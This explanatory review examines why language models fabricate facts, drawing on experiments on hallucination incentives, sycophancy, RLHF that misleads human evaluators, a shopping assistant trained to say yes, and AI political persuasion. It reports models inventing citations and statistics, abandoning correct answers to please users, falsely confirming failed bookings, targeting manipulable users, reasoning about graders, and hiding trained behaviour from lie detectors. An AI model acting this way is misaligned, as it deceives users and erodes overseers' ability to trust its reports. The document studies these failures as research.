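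The incentive explanation has drawn more criticism. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model can't be rewarded for guessing, because it only ever produces continuations and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and the SimpleQA results show that models can differ enormously in how often they produce it. GPT-4o was also more likely to abstain when it gave its answer a lower probability, according to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), and it abstained about half the time at a calibrated confidence of 77 percent.

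Other researchers doubt that missing knowledge explains most errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described one of two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out the other, and asked models which scientist it was. The eight model configurations tested answered wrongly between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time, and the models often got the deciding fact right when asked about it separately. The result shows that a false answer doesn't prove missing knowledge, although choosing the wrong scientist is different from inventing a trial.

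Kalai and colleagues tested the threshold rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they all still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

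Smaller models seem to respond much less to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention also fell slightly at the higher threshold. The models were responding to the offer of a particular reply and hardly at all to the threshold.

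Moon's result casts more doubt on the proposed remedy than on the theory. It shows that stating a penalty in a prompt may not change the behavior of models that never learned to use one. It doesn't show what would happen if the penalty were part of the training reward, as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Naboulsi used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to try to determine whether models fabricate citations because they are unable to give correct ones or because they have an incentive to fabricate. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but rarely cited works, and others had no correct citation. Twelve open models, from successive training stages of three model families, answered each question under four prompts. For the rarely cited works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated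 citation rose from 4.8 percent in pretrained models to 56.7 percent at the end of training.

Most of that rise came at supervised fine-tuning, before the models received any reward for approval, so it supports the incentive theory less strongly than it appears to. Pretrained models also rarely cited anything. One of them gave a citation in only 5.3 percent of its answers, so it had few chances to invent one.

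Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34 to 74 percent in the trained models and fell from 9 to under 1 percent in the pretrained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. The trained models may have learned that sources earn approval, or to follow instructions even when they couldn't do so honestly.

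### Telling ignorance from deliberate invention

A model that says walking lowers blood pressure by 7.4 points may lack the true figure, or it may have a more accurate figure and give a more impressive one instead. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases by whether the model has the correct answer, and found that errors were common even when it does. Such errors can still be accidents. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the term "lying" for cases that also involve an incentive to give false information.

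The simplest way to check whether a model invented a detail deliberately or out of ignorance is to ask for the fact again in a neutral setting. A model that never learned the fact will probably fail again, often with a different answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, even though it was told to give a date only if it knew it. A model that invented the detail deliberately should give the right answer in the neutral setting. If the invented detail is a whole trial, there is no right answer to recover, so the remaining option is Wei and colleagues' test of whether the model recognizes the claim as unsupported.

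Another check is to change the model's incentive without changing what it knows. If its errors come from ignorance, the error rate should be about the same whether it is trying to inform someone or to win an argument. If it invents details deliberately, it should make more errors when they help. Bluffing lies between the two. A bluffing model has low internal confidence in a detail but states it firmly, so the problem is how it learned to handle uncertainty.

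Looking inside the model is less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide some behavior, including models that deliberately made up citations on AI safety questions. These models revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. Three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81 to 85 percent on ordinary models instructed to lie, but only 50 to 65 percent on the specially trained models, where 50 is chance. A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden behavior. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

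When errors are unlikely to be detected, the reward favors the 7.4-point figure equally whether the model made it up knowingly or had no better number. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because access to a good source helps a model that lacks information but may not stop one that already fails to use the information it has.

### Predictions

If training for approval causes models to invent facts, it should increase invention most where the model doesn't know the truth. A model that can't recall a real trial to cite must either answer vaguely or make one up. But if models invent facts because they lack knowledge, false details should also be more common on obscure topics, even without training for approval. The test is therefore whether that training increases invention more on obscure topics than on familiar ones.

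Naboulsi's experiment tested a similar prediction about training in general, and the prediction failed. Fabrication did not rise significantly faster for rarely cited works than for well-known ones, and it rose more slowly on questions with no correct citation. With the first 12 models, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find, but it still didn't find the effect after adding three more. The result counts against a version of the theory in which models invent sources mainly where they have no alternative. It is weaker evidence about human approval, because the study never varied the reward.

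Models should also invent more often where checking is hard. Suppose a model knows equally little about two figures, but raters can look one up in a free online table and the other only in a printed archive. The approval theory predicts more invention about the archived figure, provided that raters actually use the table, whereas ignorance alone would produce equal error rates. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same questions and give only one copy's raters the time and tools to check. If both copies invented equally often, the chance of detection would matter much less than the added-claim model implies.

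The last prediction concerns rewards for changing someone's mind. Another fact gains the model little when the listener already agrees, but a listener who resists may be persuaded only after several more, and by then the model may have used up the true ones it knows. In the added-claim model, this resistance raises g. If an uncaught claim earns 3 points instead of 1, adding a claim with a 30 percent chance of being true raises the expected reward until the listener catches about 71 percent of false claims, up from 36 percent. If errors came only from ignorance, there would be no reason to expect the audience's opinion to affect the error rate. But people who resist may also know more or look harder for mistakes, which raises d. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, truth had its largest advantage among participants who were already confident. A resistant audience could therefore lead to more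 invention or less, depending on whether it resists because of what it knows or from conviction alone.

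## What happened when assistants were trained on human ratings

Most research on how ratings change assistants has measured sycophancy, because it is easier to test whether a model gives in to a user than whether it has invented a fact. A few experiments have measured something closer to invented facts, but the models trained were small, and in several experiments the ratings came from a language model instead of people.

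### Flattery and false agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more praise when the user said they had written it or liked it. They also often abandoned a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

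One exchange with GPT-4 shows how agreeing with a user can lead a model to invent a source. GPT-4 had correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user objected, it apologized and said the answer was India, falsely citing data from the FAO, the United Nations' food agency. The test counted the changed answer but not the false citation.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings encourage such behavior, using 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also helped.

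Optimizing for human preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, but two of the three rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

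Another of their tests compared the reward model's scores for answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with its scores for answers that corrected them. The endorsements, chosen as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, scored higher than corrections that gave no details 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsements still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent result may therefore reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement.

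Later work has weakened the idea that raters simply like to hear agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

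The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people voting on a public ranking may pick the answer they like, whereas annotators in a study of values may judge more carefully. Training on the public votes would then produce a more sycophantic model than training on the annotators' choices.

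### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on users' clicks and later withdrew. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and choices between two answers. These measures closely resemble the signal that probably contributed to the problem, so they were unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went with the users' verdict. At the time, it used its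 hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat failures on those tests as reasons to block a release.

The episode shows that a developer can train and test a model for approval and miss a serious fault. It provides much less evidence about invented facts. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. The company's two accounts don't report how many false claims the model made before and after the update, and the best figures on GPT-4o's accuracy come from political conversations in separate experiments.

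Newer models score much better on sycophancy tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-results site, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on its own test. The two companies use different tests, so their figures can't be compared with each other.

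OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, has a section on what the company calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model could in principle work out which of its claims a grader can check. OpenAI also cautions in the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

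Sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. A model can therefore do well on a test with anonymous users and still agree inappropriately more often when it has a user's profile.

### Fuller answers and warmer ones

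Invented detail is easier to study in biographies, because a checker can split each one into separate claims and look them up. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2 70B in *FLAME*. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 requests with human-written answers. Then they had it rate its own answers for how well they followed instructions, and trained it to prefer those it rated highly. No people took part in the second step, but the model tended to rate long, detailed answers higher, as people often do.

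The second step worked well as measured by helpfulness. An automated judge preferred the new model's answers to the old model's 72.9 percent of the time. The table shows how the claims in an average answer changed on three sets of factual requests.

| Requests | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after | Accuracy score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 |
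| Factual requests from a general test | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 |
| Mixed knowledge questions | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 |

False claims rose on all three sets, as expected from the algebra for a reward that favors more claims. Accuracy fell on two sets and rose on one, so the added claims were not always less accurate than the earlier ones. The biographies are the clearest case of padding with false claims. On average, each biography gained 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so only about 30 percent of the net addition was true.

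Two examples suggest that the false claims came from questions about obscure topics. Every version of the model gave a detailed and mostly correct biography of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. When asked about the much more obscure Marianne McAndrew, the model trained on its own ratings still gave a detailed answer, but with many errors. The approval theory predicts this result, but two examples are far too few to establish the theory.

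Fine-tuning on human-written answers added more errors than training on ratings did. The pretrained model, given five sample biographies in its prompt, made 13.5 false claims per biography, and fine-tuning raised that to 26.8. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to state things it didn't know, because the human writers knew things it had never learned. In Naboulsi's citation study of newer models, fine-tuning also accounted for most of the rise in errors.

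Llama-2-Chat, the version of the model that Meta trained on its own human ratings, made even more false claims, 43.6 per biography, along with 23.4 true ones. But Meta used different data at every stage, so the ratings may not have caused the increase. Researchers have since designed rewards based on fact-checking, though *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that at least one of these still increases with the number of claims when accuracy stays the same.

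Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The researchers trained the models to imitate warmer answers, so the study doesn't test what happens when raters reward warmth. But the results suggest that changing a model's tone can also change its accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did vary the reward. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favor agreement. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing it down. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The increase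 is small, given that the researchers had looked for values likely to cause it.

### An experiment with human evaluators

The most cited evidence that training on ratings makes errors harder to catch comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025). The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, a model writes a program to solve a coding problem.

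For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B using two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's judgments of arguments on this kind of question, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

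Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the answers, and paid them more for correct judgments. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three setups, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

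The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose sharply.

| Task and reward | False positive rate before training | After training | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, reward for two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

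Subtracting each rate from 100 gives the detection probability, which fell from 59 to 35 percent in the first row. The added-claim model treats that probability as fixed, but here training lowered it. With the same stakes as before, the minimum chance of being true that a claim needs to raise the expected rating would fall from about 58 to about 28 percent. If developers collected new ratings on the trained model's answers and trained on those, the second round would reward claims too doubtful to be rewarded in the first. These estimates are again rough, since the rates are for whole answers.

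The evaluators seemed to put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But most people need around 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators could only search it for support. Even before training, they misjudged more than 40 percent of answers, when guessing would get 50 percent wrong. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, they misjudged 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance.

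Some of the persuasive answers contained invented facts. One question was about what would happen if funds went to open-access journals. The untrained model's answer was wrong and gave general reasons. The trained model's answer included statistics. One was an estimate, credited to Robert Kiley and colleagues in 2008, that open-access publishing would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's economy. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence. The evaluator accepted the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason.

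However, both the trained and untrained models tended to fabricate evidence, and Wen and colleagues did not report how often each did so. They say the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while people found the trained model's more convincing. In this experiment, training may have made the model better at inventing evidence without making it do so more often. The trained model also misled people without inventing anything, such as by quoting selectively and making its arguments more consistent. In programming tasks, it wrote tangled code that people found hard to read.

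### The dispute over the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but became suspicious of the code. The starting model that Wen and colleagues supplied chose answer B 88.5 percent of the time. After training, it gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to two problems with the reading task.

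The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't compare it with the text. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases it judged that they did not. Without enough of the story to settle a question, a model can do little except guess and then defend the guess.

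Of the three setups, they reran the one with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and changed the reward model's instructions. This time, training made the model much more accurate, with about 70 percent of answers correct by the end.

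The three researchers give two figures for where that improvement began, 49 percent and 36 percent. The first is for the model before reinforcement learning, and is about what guessing between two options would produce. The second comes from their description of the training run. They mention that many answers early in the run were incomplete because the model reached its length limit before giving a final choice. If they counted those answers as wrong, that would explain a figure so far below chance. An improvement from 49 to about 70 percent is therefore the safer estimate of what the model learned about the task.

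Chandna and colleagues then went back to the shortened stories but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text alone therefore can't explain that pattern. The older model or its instructions must also have played a part, but the researchers did not test these separately.

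This result weakens the original finding less than it appears to. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, while Wen and colleagues mainly claim that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. A model that stays at chance while its reward rises could still be getting better at defending guesses. Only human evaluators could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the setup that used judgments of arguments, or the programming task. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut short, but doubt that this explains most of the effect.

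Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the story stands in for a realistic rater, since hurried people can't check a long text either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they never rewarded or instructed the model to deceive anyone.

The reply justifies what the researchers hid from the reward model better than what they hid from the model in training. A person with three minutes and the story can still look up a quotation, and a developer who wanted good answers about a document would let the model read it. But people also ask assistants about things that neither they nor the model can look up, such as an obscure trial or a minor court case. The original setup resembles that situation fairly well, though it is a poor imitation of training a model to answer questions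 about a document.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products that optimized for users' reactions, which they distinguish from the judgments of paid annotators. Carroll had studied that problem with Marcus Williams and others in a 2024 paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on the reactions of simulated users. In one setting, the assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through when the booking system had failed. In others, models learned to identify and manipulate the few users who responded well to it, even when these made up only 2 percent of the total. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

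### A shopping assistant that says yes

The largest measured increase in false claims comes from a test set in an imaginary online store. A customer who wants 8K resolution, for example, asks an assistant which of three televisions has it. The assistant has a list of each product's features, while the customer sees only the prices. The list may show that a product has the feature, that it lacks it, or neither.

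In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two small models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, before and after training for customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant presented the product as having the feature.

| What the assistant's list showed | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Llama-2-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
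| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, the assistants said yes most of the time, whatever the list showed. These answers are closer to invented specific facts than flattery is, because they are definite, checkable and unsupported. But the assistant only has to say yes, and never has to make up a name, a date or a study.

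The ratings came from a language model, although the paper describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained assistants came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, chose a product and compared pairs of conversations. Llama had no access to the products' hidden features when it rated the conversations, so it could not penalize an assistant for falsely saying that a product had one.

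The same paper includes a test of the finished assistants on real people. Participants talked to a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on the simulated customer's immediate ratings and gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, was 64 percent. People were therefore no better than the simulated customer at noticing the false claims in time. An alternative method that collects ratings after showing the rater a simulated outcome did much better.

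Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the assistant had lost track of the truth or merely stopped reporting it. They put the question about the feature to the model in multiple-choice form, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief, p. They then recorded its explicit claim to the customer as y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

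where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims over many questions. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because such a liar has to keep track of the truth. The sign of r tells the two cases apart.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of claims and 0.1 to the other half. If it asserts the first half and denies the second, its index is 0. If its probabilities stay the same but it asserts all of the first half and 80 percent of the second, the correlation between its probabilities and its assertions falls from 1 to 0.33, and the index rises to 0.67.

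In the store, training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This fits the last row of the table above, since the model could read in its own list that the product lacked the feature. But a probability from a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of what a model believes. The index also rises whenever a model says yes to nearly everything, even if it does so out of learned habit rather than indifference to the truth.

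The results partly support the prediction that training for approval increases invention most where the model doesn't know the truth. After this training, the odds that Llama-3-8B gave a false or unsupported yes rose about 21-fold when the list didn't show whether the feature was present, and about 16-fold when it showed that the feature was missing. The difference is statistically significant, but the second increase is also very large, so having the information did little to stop the assistant from misleading customers.

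The trained assistants also misled customers with true statements, a practice called paltering. An automated judge found that paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points and unverified claims by 55.6. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that met it. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 points before training to 0.89 afterward, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. Paltering therefore hurt the trained assistant's customers most, though human judges agreed poorly with one another about which answers contained it.

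The effect was much weaker outside the store. Unverified claims rose by about 9 percentage points in 2,400 conversations with other kinds of advisers, and by about 4 on political questions. Llama-3-8B's average score on a separate group of hallucination tests in *RLHS* barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43. The model seems to have learned mainly to say yes to shoppers, and only slightly to invent facts in general.

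### Whether the rater could see the facts

The four training experiments reached different results, and much of the difference matches what the rater could see.

| Experiment | Who or what gave the ratings | Facts available to the rater | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The model itself | Only what it had already learned | More false claims on all three sets |
| Wen and colleagues, reading task | Reward models trained on people's judgments | The argument, but no story | More approval, little change in accuracy |
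| Chandna and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's preferences | The full story | Accuracy rose to about 70 percent |
| Liang and colleagues | A language model playing a customer | Prices, but no features | Many more false claims about features |

The experiments also differ in their models, their tasks, and what the trained model could see. When Chandna and colleagues restored the story, they gave it to both the model and its rater, so either change could explain the gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward by adding a run that trained the model on actual correctness. The model then became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

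In the reading task, the model may have invented evidence because it had never seen the relevant part of the story. The store experiment suggests that a model can also make false claims when it has the facts, if its rater can't see them. The shopping assistant had the product's features in its instructions, but after training it still misreported features the product lacked about two-thirds of the time.

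But rewarding true answers does not always prevent invention. In a smaller experiment with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues built pairs of biographies in which the preferred one came from a version of the model that could look things up. The preferred biographies were more accurate on average, scoring about 55 against 39, so a rater who checked every claim would usually have chosen them too. Training on these pairs raised the number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9 and slightly lowered the number of true ones. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the preferred biographies contained facts the model had never learned, so it could match the amount of information in them only by making up facts.

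## Political persuasion experiments: more claims, less accuracy

Persuasion experiments measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, rather than whether they liked an answer. Political issues suit these experiments because people already have opinions that a model must argue against, and because policy arguments tend to involve statistics. In the largest experiment so far, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims and get a larger share of them wrong. It is much less clear whether the inaccurate claims helped persuade people.

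### Counting and checking the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the studies included 42,357 different people. The team recruited only adults in the UK, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 issues, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

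Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of up to ten turns. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as cats or working in an office. The persuasive effect, measured as the gap between the two groups' final ratings, averaged 9.4 points. In a follow-up with some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

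To measure information density, the team had GPT-4o list the checkable statements in every message, leaving out common knowledge. This produced 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The team counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent did.

Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. Their average judgments correlated at 0.87 with the automated count of claims and at 0.84 with the automated accuracy scores. The researchers picked messages that varied widely in accuracy, but all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the automated scoring is reliable for the other 18 models.

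The share of GPT-4.5's claims that were accurate also varied between studies, from 70 percent in the second to 81 percent in the third, although the team used the same issues and the same eight kinds of instruction in both. That gap is as large as several of the effects the team measured, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Some of the inaccurate claims may also be figures that were correct when the model's training data ended.

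### What happens when a model is asked for facts

In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. One told it to lead with evidence the user probably hadn't seen and to cite specific studies and experts. Others told it to use stories, appeal to moral values, or listen before arguing. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, and it also produced the most claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the plausible range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

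More claims did not always mean more persuasion. In the third study, a prompt to stress what other people believe produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was slightly less persuasive. Persuasion correlated more strongly with how much participants felt they had learned (0.90) than with the number of claims. This makes it unlikely that the link between information and persuasion is just a result of how GPT-4o counted claims.

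The information prompt lowered accuracy in every model in the third study. The table compares it with the average of the other seven prompts.

| Model | Claims per conversation, other prompts → information prompt | Share accurate | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
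| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Multiplying the number of claims by the accuracy rate gives a rough estimate of how accurate the added claims were. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 2 false claims per conversation with the other prompts and about 10.5 with the information prompt. About 54 percent of the claims it added with the information prompt were accurate, compared with about 82 percent for the August 2024 version, which added far fewer claims, and about 28 percent for Grok-3, which added the most.

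A model would likely produce this pattern if it ran out of relevant facts and kept making claims. The instruction to include information the user was unlikely to know may also have led models to use more obscure facts. The prompt also included a request for specific studies, much like the request for citations that increased fabrication in Naboulsi's experiment.

Because the team assigned prompts at random, the prompt itself must have caused the loss of accuracy. But the models' training was the same in both columns, so the result shows the effect of instructions. It is relevant to training only if a reward for changing minds affects a model the same way the information prompt did.

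### Choosing the replies that change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that with their persuasion reward model, a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. The model chose from 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second study and from 20 in the third. All the candidates for a turn came from the same prompt, so the reward model could not, for example, switch a conversation from storytelling to statistics.

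The team also fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first study. The table shows the change from each method, compared with the same models without it.

| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Share accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
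| Imitation, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Reward model, company models, second study | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.20 (not significant) |
| Reward model, company models, third study | +0.80 | +0.32 (borderline) | −0.30 (not significant) |

Selecting for persuasion had a small effect on the open models, in the direction the approval theory predicts. A model that made five claims per conversation before selection, 75 percent of them accurate, would make about 6.2 afterward, 73 percent of them accurate. False claims would rise from about 1.3 to 1.7 per conversation.

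The extra claims probably account for only a small part of the gain in persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 3.3 points out of 100, which would account for about 1.3 points of the gain on the same kind of estimate. The reward model may have scored replies higher when they felt informative for reasons other than the number of facts in them.

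Selecting replies with the reward model had much less effect on the companies' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which leaves less variation to select from. This fits the algebra of optimization, in which false claims increase only if candidate replies differ in how many they contain. Reinforcement learning could change a model more than these figures suggest, because it is not limited to the replies the model already tends to give.

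Imitation, by contrast, improved accuracy. Most of the dialogues the open models copied came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than they were, and some of that accuracy may have carried over. This is hard to reconcile with the biography experiment described earlier, in which fine-tuning on answers by better-informed writers nearly doubled a model's false claims. But the open models had already been fine-tuned once on ordinary conversations, so any similar loss of accuracy might have happened before the comparison began.

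The largest contrast was between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size and differed mainly in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the accuracy of its claims was 12.5 points lower. The gain in persuasion is bigger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power in pretraining. Giving more weight to users' approval could have produced both changes, but so could many other things, and the researchers could not observe what OpenAI had altered.

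### Counting the false claims

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed with the position at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent in the average conversation. (In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly lower figures of 22.1 claims and 29.7 percent.)

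| | Claims | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 5.6 | about 0.9 | about 4.7 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 22.5 | about 6.8 | about 15.8 |

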